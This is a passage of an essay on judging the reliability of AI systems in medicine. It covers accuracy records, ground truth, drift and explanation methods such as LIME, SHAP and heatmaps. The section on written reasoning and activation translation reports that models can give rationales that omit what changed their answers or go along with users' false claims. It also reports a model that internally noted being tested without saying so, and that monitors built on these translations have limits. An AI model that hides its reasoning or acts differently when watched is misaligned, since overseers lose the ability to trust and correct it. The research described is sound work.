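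Similar outputs matter because one of a system's answers can be right much more often than another. Suppose, as before, that the system reports pneumonia in 95% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't, and that 100 of 1,000 patients have it. It will report pneumonia for 95 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but its pneumonia reports are right in only 95 cases out of 140, or 68%. Its reports of no pneumonia are right more than 99% of the time. Buijsman would also include the five missed cases in the range, because the correct belief in those cases was also that the patient had pneumonia. The physician can leave them out, because the system has reported pneumonia for her patient, who therefore can't be one of the five.

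He doesn't specify the size of the range, but wants it large enough that a lucky streak doesn't count as reliability and small enough to exclude very different conditions. Those limits are sensible, but they don't settle whether the physician should count all chest films, all marked films, or only films where the heatmap highlighted the marker.

### Whether past success can be enough

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone can't justify the belief that a deep learning model is reliable. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but on other grounds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

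1. A test score is a guide to future cases only if they resemble the test cases.
2. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use. A good score doesn't reveal which kind of model the user has.
3. In many fields, unusual cases are common when taken together, so a test set will miss a lot of them.
4. With a traditional scientific model, scientists can examine how it represents its subject and work out where it will fail. They can't do this with a deep learning model, because it is opaque.
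5. So they can't establish from the score alone when the model is reliable and when it isn't.

To illustrate step 3, imagine 500 rare conditions, each of which appears on one chest film in 10,000. Together they would affect about 5% of films. A test set of 1,000 films would contain examples of fewer than 50 of these conditions, so the system would later be used on more than 450 that nobody tested it on. *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) observes more generally that models with impressive accuracy under training conditions often fail unexpectedly in real settings.

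The best reply is that a record can justify reliance under the conditions in which it was collected. Suppose the hospital takes a random sample of 1,000 of its own recent films, checks the model's answers, and finds that 950 are right. That is good evidence of roughly 95% accuracy on its current patients, whatever happens inside the model. It doesn't matter that training could have produced a different model, because the hospital tested the one it uses, where it uses it. Rare conditions don't make the count unreliable either, because a random sample includes them in about the right proportion, and since each answer is either right or wrong, no single film can change the total by more than one. This reply fits Buijsman's view, which doesn't require a system to be reliable on inputs unlike the present one.

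The reply works for averages, but the physician wants to know about one odd film. To treat it as similar to the films in the sample, she needs some idea of what the system responds to, since two films that look alike to her may differ in something it relies on. Opacity is therefore a problem again, and an accurate explanation could supply some of the missing information. Duede's conclusion is too strong for a hospital deciding whether to use a system on its ordinary patients, but he is right about the physician's case.

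### What counted as the right answer

To score a system, someone has to decide what the right answers were. These answers are called the ground truth, although in medicine they are often just expert opinions.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month study of how managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools. Developers reported each tool's performance mainly as an AUC, which measures how well the tool separates, say, cancers from healthy tissue, not the percentage of answers it gets right. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

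| Tool | Reported AUC or similar score | What the developers took as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average assessment of three paediatric radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists |
| Outlining of brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist |
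| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis after a year |

The managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own cases, and all five disappointed them. Looking for reasons, they found that experts often disagreed about bone age and where a tumour ends. The experts who labelled mammograms for one tool had worked without the patient's earlier images, which radiologists are expected to consult in practice. One manager said of the standard they were using, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

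The study is good evidence that a high score can fail to carry over to a new hospital, but weaker evidence about why. The developers of the two breast tools had used biopsies or follow-up to establish the correct diagnoses, so reliance on expert opinion can't fully explain the drop in performance. The hospital's own trials relied mostly on its radiologists' opinions, so where a tool disagreed with them, either could have been wrong. One manager thought both were often wrong.

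Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10 to 20% of cases. Suppose a radiologist is wrong on 10 of 100 films, and a system agrees with the radiologist on 95. If all five disagreements fall on films the radiologist got wrong, the system is right on 95. If none do, it shares all ten of the radiologist's mistakes and adds five of its own, so it is right on only 85. A system that learned from radiologists' labels may well have learned some of their mistakes. A perfect system would agree with this radiologist on only 90 films, so its agreement rate would understate its accuracy.

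A record can also leave out cases whose correct answers become known late. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a test of an AI system on past mammograms from 1,254 women with breast cancer. The system gave its highest score, 10 out of 10, to 93% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 40% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The figure for all the cancers was 80%, so a clinic that counted only the cancers found at screening would have overestimated the system's performance. Similarly, if the physician's hospital orders CT scans only for patients with a pneumonia report, many of the system's missed cases will never enter its record.

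### What has changed since the test

An accuracy figure describes a particular version of a system, used on particular data and patients. If the developer has since updated the model, the old record belongs to a different system. A new X-ray machine may produce films unlike those in the test. Even if the model and the machine are the same, the patients may be different, or other conditions may have changed since the test.

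Buijsman gives examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. Systems that predicted product demand worked well until people suddenly bought far more face masks and hand gel. Fraud detection systems treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, which stopped being a useful sign once ordinary customers made such purchases too. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) advise people who rely on machine learning because of its past success to watch for such drift and to keep checking that a model fits the population it serves.

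A pneumonia report can become much less trustworthy when the patients change, even if overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the hospital moves the X-ray system to a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the system still reports pneumonia in 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. It will report pneumonia for 19 patients who have it and 49 who don't. Overall accuracy is still 95%, but a pneumonia report is right only 28% of the time, compared with 68% at the hospital.

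A long record can also hide a recent decline. If a system was right on 855 of its first 900 films and 75 of the latest 100, its overall accuracy has dropped only from 95% to 93%. It is better to track recent cases separately. For example, a hospital could investigate whenever it finds ten or more errors in the latest 100 cases with known answers. If accuracy had dropped to 85%, the hospital would catch the decline about 94% of the time. If accuracy were still 95%, it would have a false alarm about 3% of the time. But the hospital would have to keep finding out the right answers, including for patients nobody suspected of having pneumonia.

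### The system alone or people working with it

Many accuracy figures come from retrospective tests, in which researchers run a system on old cases and compare its answers with what happened. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports a large one, covering 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark. The researchers compared the AI system with the first of the two radiologists who had read each mammogram. When they set the system to raise about as many false alarms as these radiologists, its overall accuracy was similar to theirs. But it caught fewer of the cancers that screening had found (1,156, against the radiologists' 1,252) and more interval cancers (117, against 39).

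The system and the radiologists therefore made different mistakes, which suggests that they could do better together. But the old files can't show whether a radiologist who saw the system's output would have caught the extra cancers or abandoned her own correct finding.

People also don't always behave in a test as they do at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms from past screening, half of them with cancer. Without AI, they detected 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. When the same mammograms had gone through routine screening, where cancer is rare, 61% of the cancers were detected and 98% of the healthy women were cleared. With AI support in the test, detection fell to 75% and correct clearances rose to 86%. An AI system that beats radiologists in a test like this might not beat them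 in a clinic.

A randomised trial in a working screening programme avoids much of this uncertainty. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main results of a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system assessed the risk and gave the radiologists decision support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms in this group, while two read the high-risk ones.

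Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference was not statistically significant (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set for concluding that AI-supported screening was no worse.

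These results are strong evidence for the screening procedure as a whole. They don't measure the accuracy of the AI system by itself, because radiologists made the decisions. They also can't show how much of the benefit came from the system's help in finding cancers and how much came from its choice of which mammograms got a second reader. A clinic that used the same software to replace radiologists couldn't rely on these results, and a radiologist who doubts one of the system's findings can't treat 80.5% as the probability that the finding is right.

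Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give a philosophical reason for testing people and systems together. They argue that reliability belongs to the whole process that produces a person's belief, which includes both the system's output and how she interprets it. In their example, a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator might take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more careful. The same output could therefore be part of a reliable process for one operator and an unreliable one for the other. For the physician, the most relevant record would show how often doctors like her were right after seeing the system's report and its heatmap.

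### How bad the errors are

Two systems with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose an unnecessary scan counts as 1 unit of harm and a fatal missed diagnosis as 1,000, and two systems each make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, so both are 95% accurate. If all of the first system's errors are unnecessary scans, it does 50 units of harm. If the second system's errors are 49 unnecessary scans and one fatal missed diagnosis, it does 1,049.

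The philosopher Paul Humphreys went further in a 2020 talk, arguing that an egregious error can undermine a system's reliability itself, even if such errors are too rare to affect its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with a face recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then picks out an innocent person. On Humphreys's view, that one mistake is enough reason to stop treating the program as a source of knowledge. Durán also cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Software that had worked on the Ariane 4 failed when it tried to store a velocity value too large for the space available.

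Durán takes the challenge seriously but denies that one such error always justifies giving up on a system. Some errors are random accidents, which he calls epistemic bad luck, and don't show that anything is wrong with the system in general. To tell whether an error was random, he suggests running the system again under similar conditions. If the error recurs in independent runs, it is probably systematic.

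Durán's response to systematic errors depends on their cause. If a face recognition program fails because people have started wearing masks, users should suspend their belief in its reliability until the old conditions return or someone fixes the program. If they judged reliability by the wrong indicator, they should replace the indicator. If they overlooked something, they may need other people to notice it. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were under her name. Durán thinks that doctors and researchers can preserve a system's reliability by scrutinizing such results, though he admits that his conditions probably don't cover every case.

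The rerun test is the weakest part of this reply. Many image classifiers give the same answer whenever they are given the same film, so even a freak error would recur and look systematic. Testing slightly altered copies of the film, or other films with the same feature, would be more informative. Durán's distinction between suspending belief and revoking it is more useful. A physician who learns of a terrible error on a marked film can stop relying on the system for marked films until someone has investigated, and still use it for the rest.

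Humphreys is nevertheless right that a count of errors leaves something out. Reporting pneumonia on a knee X-ray is better evidence that a system isn't responding to the lungs than misreading a faint shadow would be. The kind of error can therefore change what a user should expect on other films, even when there are few errors.

How good a record needs to be also depends on how serious the errors could be. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold for calling a process reliable should depend on what is morally at stake. The managers whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed judged the chest X-ray tool in a similar way. They would tolerate some false alarms because the tool only moved urgent cases up the queue, and radiologists still made every diagnosis. The same error rate would be much harder to accept in a tool that decided which patients to send home.

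Records are least informative about rare and serious errors. One fatal error in 1,000 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If the physician is worried about such an error, a quick check may be worthwhile even on a type of film the system usually gets right.

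## Checking that the explanation describes what the system did

The physician's heatmap may be wrong. The system could have found a real shadow in the left lung while the program that draws the heatmap mistakenly put the bright patch in the corner. In that case, the heatmap gives her no new reason to question the diagnosis.

This can happen often even with a good explaining tool. Suppose the system relies on a marker in 20 of 1,000 films, and the heatmap correctly shows this in 18 of them. Suppose the heatmap also highlights a marker in 45 of the other 980 films, where the system did not rely on one. The tool is right about the marker on 95% of films, but only 18 of the 63 suspicious heatmaps the physician sees (29%) correctly show what the system relied on.

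### How errors get into feature weights

The errors are easiest to see in methods that work from a list of facts. Imagine a second system that predicts pneumonia from a patient's record. It gives a score of 1 to patients who have both a fever and crackles (a rattling sound in the lungs) and 0 to everyone else. To explain a score of 1, LIME fits its linear formula to altered copies of the case. With one copy for each combination of the two signs, all counted equally, the best fit is

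score ≈ −0.25 + 0.5 × fever + 0.5 × crackles.

This suggests that a fever alone raises the score by half a point, when a fever alone doesn't change it. The formula is off by 0.25 on all four copies, because no linear formula can represent a system that responds only when two signs appear together. LIME normally gives more weight to the copies closest to the case, which changes the numbers but doesn't remove the problem.

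The weights also depend on how much the copies' values differ from the patient's. Suppose a system raises its score once a patient's temperature passes 38°C, and this patient's is 38.5°C. If the copies vary the temperature by up to 0.3 degrees, they all stay above 38°C, and temperature gets a weight of zero. If they vary it by up to a degree, some fall below 38°C, and temperature gets a positive weight. A physician who saw only the zero might conclude that the system had ignored the fever.

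SHAP instead averages a fact's effect over combinations of the other facts. The weight of fact j for patient x is

Φⱼ(x) = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}, x) − v(J, x) ].

Here d is the number of facts, and J runs over every set of facts that leaves out j. The term v(J, x) is the system's average output when the facts in J have the patient's values and the rest vary. The fraction makes the result an average over all the orders in which someone could add the facts.

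When facts in a patient's record are correlated, the explanation depends on how the method varies the facts it treats as unknown. Suppose a system gives a score of 1 to patients in intensive care and 0 to all others. Half of past patients were in intensive care, and staff used a portable X-ray machine for exactly those patients. The record includes the type of machine, but the system ignores it. One version of SHAP varies the unknown facts as they vary among real patients who share the known ones. Since only intensive care patients had the portable machine, adding that fact raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, and the ward and the machine each get a weight of 0.25. A physician could reasonably object to a diagnosis that depended on the type of machine, but this system's diagnosis did not depend on it.

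In another widely used version, the unknown facts vary independently of the known ones. This version correctly gives the ward 0.5 and the machine 0. But calculating these weights requires running the system on combinations that never occur, such as intensive care patients without the portable machine. The system may behave strangely on such cases, which then affects the weights calculated for real patients.

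Heatmaps can also change when the system's answer doesn't. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shifted all the input data by a constant amount. The network's predictions stayed the same, but several kinds of heatmap highlighted the wrong features.

### When methods disagree

Two methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg discussed such conflicts in a December 2023 talk, which Jessica described on a Columbia University statistics blog. Von Luxburg added that slight changes in how developers train a model can greatly change its explanations. A lender could therefore pick whichever method gives a rejected applicant the least to object to, and the explanation would still be faithful by some definition.

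A disagreement between the two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats explanations as summary statistics, which reduce a complicated function to a few numbers. A town can have a mean income of 60,000 dollars and a median of 35,000. LIME and SHAP weights can likewise differ because LIME estimates how the output changes among cases close to the patient's, while SHAP divides up the difference between the patient's score and the average score. A user who reads either set of weights as a list of the system's reasons is misinterpreting it.

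Von Luxburg and her co-authors have since proved limits on what a user can learn from such numbers. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with every system consistent with what the user already knows, such as all decision trees. The output for one patient rules out the trees that would have given a different output, and the explanation rules out some more. They call the explanation informative if it also restricts what the system could do on other patients. More exactly, there must be some chance that, on a random sample of cases, the trees left after the user sees the explanation can produce fewer patterns of answers than the trees left after the output alone.

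SHAP weights are provably uninformative if the system could be any decision tree, however large, but they become informative if the user knows that the tree has only a few levels. The same holds for gradients, which show how steeply the output changes at the patient's values. Suppose a score is 0.6 at 38.5°C and its slope at that temperature is 0.2 per degree. If the slope can change by at most 0.1 with each degree, the score at 39.5°C must lie between 0.75 and 0.85. If the slope can change without limit, the score at 39.5°C could be anything.

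A more detailed explanation doesn't solve the problem. Von Luxburg's talk covered an extension of SHAP that assigns weights to combinations of facts as well as to single ones. The extension can describe a system exactly if it includes combinations as large as any the system uses. But 20 facts form over a million combinations, too many for anyone to read.

These proofs cover tables of facts, not images, but heatmaps of large networks probably have the same problem. An explanation can still be useful when it only has to suggest what to test. For example, a physician who sees a large weight on the type of machine can change that entry and run the system again.

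### Whether the explaining tool needs explaining too

Durán and Jongsma object that the heatmap program needs explaining too. Their objection leads to a regress, because the physician would need a third program to explain the second, and so on.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies by separating two worries. The first is that the explaining tool is itself a black box. This is generally false, because such tools often don't use machine learning, and a programmer can follow every step of LIME. The second is that the tool misdescribes the system, even if its own workings are clear. Buijsman accepts this worry for linear approximations but sees no regress in principle, because some explanations correctly report part of what the system does.

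Counterfactual explanations support him best. Suppose a program's explanation for a rejected loan is that the bank's model would have approved it if the applicant had earned 2,000 dollars more. Anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income and see whether the answer changes. This check works even if nobody understands how the program found the figure, so it doesn't require a further explanation of the program.

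The fidelity of heatmaps also seems to be directly in question, although Buijsman thinks that only people's interpretations of them are. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment that compared heatmaps of trained networks with heatmaps of networks that had the same design but random settings. For most methods, the two looked very similar. A random network hasn't learned to recognise anything, so a map that looks the same for both can't be showing what the trained one learned. Schuster and Boge also mention a case in which nearly identical heatmaps accompanied two very different predictions. Heatmaps therefore need testing too, but the physician can test them against the system's behaviour without a third program.

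### Written reasoning

A language model's rationale raises a separate problem, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text. No fixed procedure calculates it from the model's workings.

You can test what decided an answer by removing a suspected cause and asking again. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They showed it 31 multiple-choice questions at a time. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square from that question and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it; otherwise, the model had probably just made a mistake.

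They designed this as a simple version of a practical question. When a model repeats a user's false claim, did it know the claim was false and go along with the user, or was it confused? They cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that a model's written reasoning can't always settle this.

An auditor can use the same design to measure how often rationales omit what changed the answer. The rate should include only cases where the hint made a difference. Suppose a hint changes 50 of 200 answers, and 30 of those 50 rationales don't mention it. The omission rate is 60%. Dividing by all 200 would give 15%, which is too low because the hint didn't change the other 150 answers.

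Omissions may become more common as models improve and can do more of their work without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

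Whether a rationale describes what the system did affects what a user should conclude when the rationale is bad. Suppose a language model reads a patient's chest X-ray and blood results and reports pneumonia. Its rationale describes a shadow in the right lung, but the X-ray shows one only in the left. The model may have based its answer on the blood results and invented the sentence about the right lung. In that case, the answer could be as reliable as the model's usual answers, and a user who rejected it because of that sentence might be wrong to do so. Or the model may have misread the X-ray and drawn the wrong conclusion.

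It helps to know whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. If the explanation came first, it was part of the model's input for the answer, so a mistake in it could have affected the answer. If the explanation came afterward, a mistake in it can't have caused the answer, though both could have the same cause.

The physician can also ask the question again in several new conversations. If the model diagnoses pneumonia every time but gives different reasons, what it said about the right lung probably didn't determine the diagnosis. She could delete the blood results and see whether the answer changes. If the flawed sentence didn't affect the answer, the error no longer counts against the diagnosis. But the rationale no longer supports the diagnosis either, so she has only the model's track record and her own checks to rely on. She should be just as cautious about a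 rationale that reads well, because it can leave out the real cause just as easily.

### Translating a model's internal activity into text

To avoid depending on a model's own account, some researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original, but it doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful.

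The method has still been useful. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

The descriptions seem to convey the gist of a passage but invent many of the details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four translators that Anthropic had released. For each one, more than 75% of the statements in the descriptions either contradicted the text that the target model had been reading or had no support in it. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offered three other names. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions answered questions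 about the text, such as its topic or sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

Lek and colleagues checked the descriptions against the text, not the model's internal computation, so some of the unsupported statements could reflect things the model had inferred. But they trained three translators themselves and found that unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result for an earlier tool by Chalnev. The tool's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

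So far, these tools have made little progress in showing what changed the answer, which is the question that matters most here. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, a separate model read the translation and judged whether the misleading square had influenced Qwen's answer. Better designs improved the scores on most of their tests, but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that several methods of reading activations, including this kind of translation, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

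Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false statements by rewarding true ones near the end of training. When they rewarded accuracy throughout, the descriptions became vague.

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on translations of a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that people don't yet understand their limits well. If a translation suggests that a model relied on something improper, an auditor should treat it as a lead and test it by changing the input.

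### Testing the heatmap

The most direct test of the physician's heatmap is to cover the marker and run the system again. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that an explanation is credible only if it leads to predictions that could turn out false, especially predictions that rival explanations don't share. They are mainly interested in what scientists can learn about the world from AI models, but the same standard is reasonable for a claim about the model itself.

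If the marker drove the pneumonia report, covering it should lower the system's pneumonia score, but if the heatmap program made an error, the score should barely change.

Suppose the physician thinks H and its rival are equally likely at first. She expects a sharp drop in the score 90% of the time if H is true and 5% of the time if the rival is true. If the score drops sharply, the probability of H rises to 0.45 / 0.475, or about 95%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.05 / 0.525, or about 10%.

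Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a claim explains a piece of evidence E. Leaving out the background information, it is

[ p(H | E) − p(H | not-E) ] / [ p(H | E) + p(H | not-E) ].

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that H is irrelevant to E. If E is the sharp drop, the result is about 0.82. If E is the text marker in the corner of the film, the result is close to 0, because both claims fit the marker equally well.

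They also describe a similar test from particle physics. When researchers removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data, its performance collapsed. This was good evidence that the network had been using that information, but it didn't show how.

The details of the covering test matter:

- The patch should match the surrounding background, because a black rectangle could affect the system in its own right.
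- A patch of the same size elsewhere on the film serves as a comparison. If both patches lower the score equally, the system may just be reacting to edited films.
- The physician should look at the score as well as the diagnosis. A fall from 0.92 to 0.55 might leave the report at "pneumonia" while showing that the marker mattered a great deal.
- She should also try covering the lungs. If the marker and a shadow in the lung are each enough to produce the report, covering only one of them will change nothing.

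A physician may be unable to run edited films through the hospital's system, but an auditor or the developer should be able to. An auditor can also repeat the test on many films. If covering the marker reverses 40 of 100 pneumonia reports and covering the comparison patch reverses 3, the system often relies on markers. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose the same kind of test for the Dutch benefits classifier, changing only the applicant's nationality.

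Rerunning the explanation is another useful check. Schuster and Boge require that a single method give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. If z₁ and z₂ are two cases with their outputs, and X(z) is the explanation of a case, the first half of the requirement is

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ,

where d′ and d measure the distance between cases and between explanations. People have to choose the limits ε and δ to suit the situation. Schuster and Boge cite a comparison of many methods in which none fully met this half. Methods based on gradients did better than those that treat the system as a black box.

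LIME makes new random copies on each run, so a user can run it ten times and see how often the same feature ranks first. Grad-CAM normally repeats the same calculation, so running it again on the same film is pointless. The physician could instead brighten the film slightly. If the system's output stays the same but the heatmap's bright patch moves from the corner to the lung, she shouldn't rely much on either map. She could also look at heatmaps of quite different films. If the corner is bright even on films that have no marker there, the patch is probably an artefact.

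Comparing two methods makes sense once each has passed this check on its own. Schuster and Boge want methods with the same aim to agree about the same case and to differ when the cases differ. A heatmap of one film has a different aim from a list of what the system relies on in general, so comparing them would prove little. The methods should also have different weaknesses. A heatmap made from Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, would be a better comparison for Grad-CAM than a second map that works almost the same way. Even then, Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can all be wrong.

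If the results conflict, the covering test should normally decide, because it tests the diagnostic system itself, while rerunning and comparing explanations tests only the tools that produce them. Suppose two explanation methods highlight the marker, but the score stays at 0.92 with the marker covered and drops to 0.10 with the lungs covered. The system didn't depend on the marker to report pneumonia, and the physician can go back to relying on its record for films like this one. If the score instead drops to 0.30 when she covers only the marker, the heatmap correctly showed what the system used, though the patient may still have pneumonia.

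## Telling a sign of error from an unfamiliar but sound reason

Suppose the covering test confirms that the text marker drove the pneumonia report. The physician now knows that the heatmap was faithful, but no radiology textbook lists such a marker as a sign of pneumonia. She has to decide whether the system learned a mistake or picked up a clue that works for reasons she hasn't thought of.

### Robbins's Catch-22

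Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explanations only help people who could have managed without machine learning, which he calls a Catch-22. He imagines a bank whose system explains its loan decisions. If the system rejects an applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, an employee should overrule it. If it approves someone because he has little debt compared with his savings, the employee can let the decision stand. But the employee can only tell good reasons from bad ones if he already knows which considerations are acceptable. In that case, Robbins argues, the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program.

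Robbins also discusses reasons that nobody has evaluated yet. If a system based a diagnosis partly on a very specific eye colour, doctors couldn't immediately tell whether that was acceptable. They could test whether the eye colour predicts the disease and, if it does, use it in future diagnoses. Until then, the explanation doesn't justify the diagnosis.

Buijsman replies that people can often judge whether a reason is good even when they can't state a rule for it. Most people can tell whether someone has recognised a cat on the right basis, but nobody has written down exactly what makes something a cat. Passengers can tell whether a driver is making decisions for good reasons, even if they can't fully describe how to drive. People turned to machine learning because such rules are so hard to write.

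*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, provides some evidence for this reply. They built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Medical experts had earlier divided measurements such as age into bands they considered clinically meaningful, for example 64 to 68 years. The model's AUC was about 0.01 higher when it was trained on the exact values. The gain is small, but the best and worst methods in the study differed by less than 0.02. The experts knew that age was an acceptable consideration, but they hadn't written the best rule for using it.

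The physician needs even less knowledge to object to the marker, since someone who can't read an X-ray could raise the same doubt.

Robbins's eye-colour example is harder to answer. When a reason is merely unfamiliar, knowing the field may not be enough to tell whether it is sound. Experts who doubted a system's reasons have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong.

### Cases where the doubt was right

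In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact a weight. But another of the researchers' systems, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than others.

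Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate. The researchers decided against using the neural networks. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell whether the networks had learned other patterns like it, such as one for pregnant women.

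Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in 2015. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Their model adds up a separate score for each fact and for a few pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each f is a curve or chart that a doctor can inspect, so the model itself is the explanation. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Doctors could correct the model by setting the asthma score to zero or making it positive.

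An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. Suppose 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die when they go to intensive care, and 20 in 100 would die if doctors sent them home. A model that gives them a 5% risk will look accurate on past patients. But if a hospital sent them home because of that score, 15 more in every 100 would die. Caruana notes in slides from a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen under the usual care, which the model predicts well.

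Early systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had a different problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on the kind of data that published systems had used. The COVID-19 X-rays came from a collection of 408 images that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the text markers, therefore distinguished the X-rays with COVID-19 from the others.

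The networks did very well on new films from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on films from hospitals in Spain. Heatmaps often highlighted text markers, image edges and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between one film with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the sick one. Almost all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size changed the odds less.

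*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports similar results for three published systems. All were more than 86% accurate on test images from the dataset their developers had used, and much worse on images from elsewhere. A clinical review of 500 heatmaps for the original test images found that the systems often focused on bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in the lungs that are typical of COVID-19. Since the systems were mostly right on these images, many of the odd heatmaps must have accompanied correct answers. The heatmaps were a good reason to doubt the systems, but anyone who rejected a particular answer because of its heatmap would often have rejected a correct one.

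### Cases where the doubt was misplaced

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some expert commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professional players came to admire the move. Robbins mentions the move as a case where an explanation might have taught people something.

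Move 37 shows that experts can mistake a good choice for an error because nobody they know would have made it. But Go is an unusually favourable case for trusting the machine, because the rules in the match were the same as in training and the program could play millions of practice games to see which moves led to wins. In a hospital, the X-ray machines, the patients and the markers on the images can all change after a system is trained.

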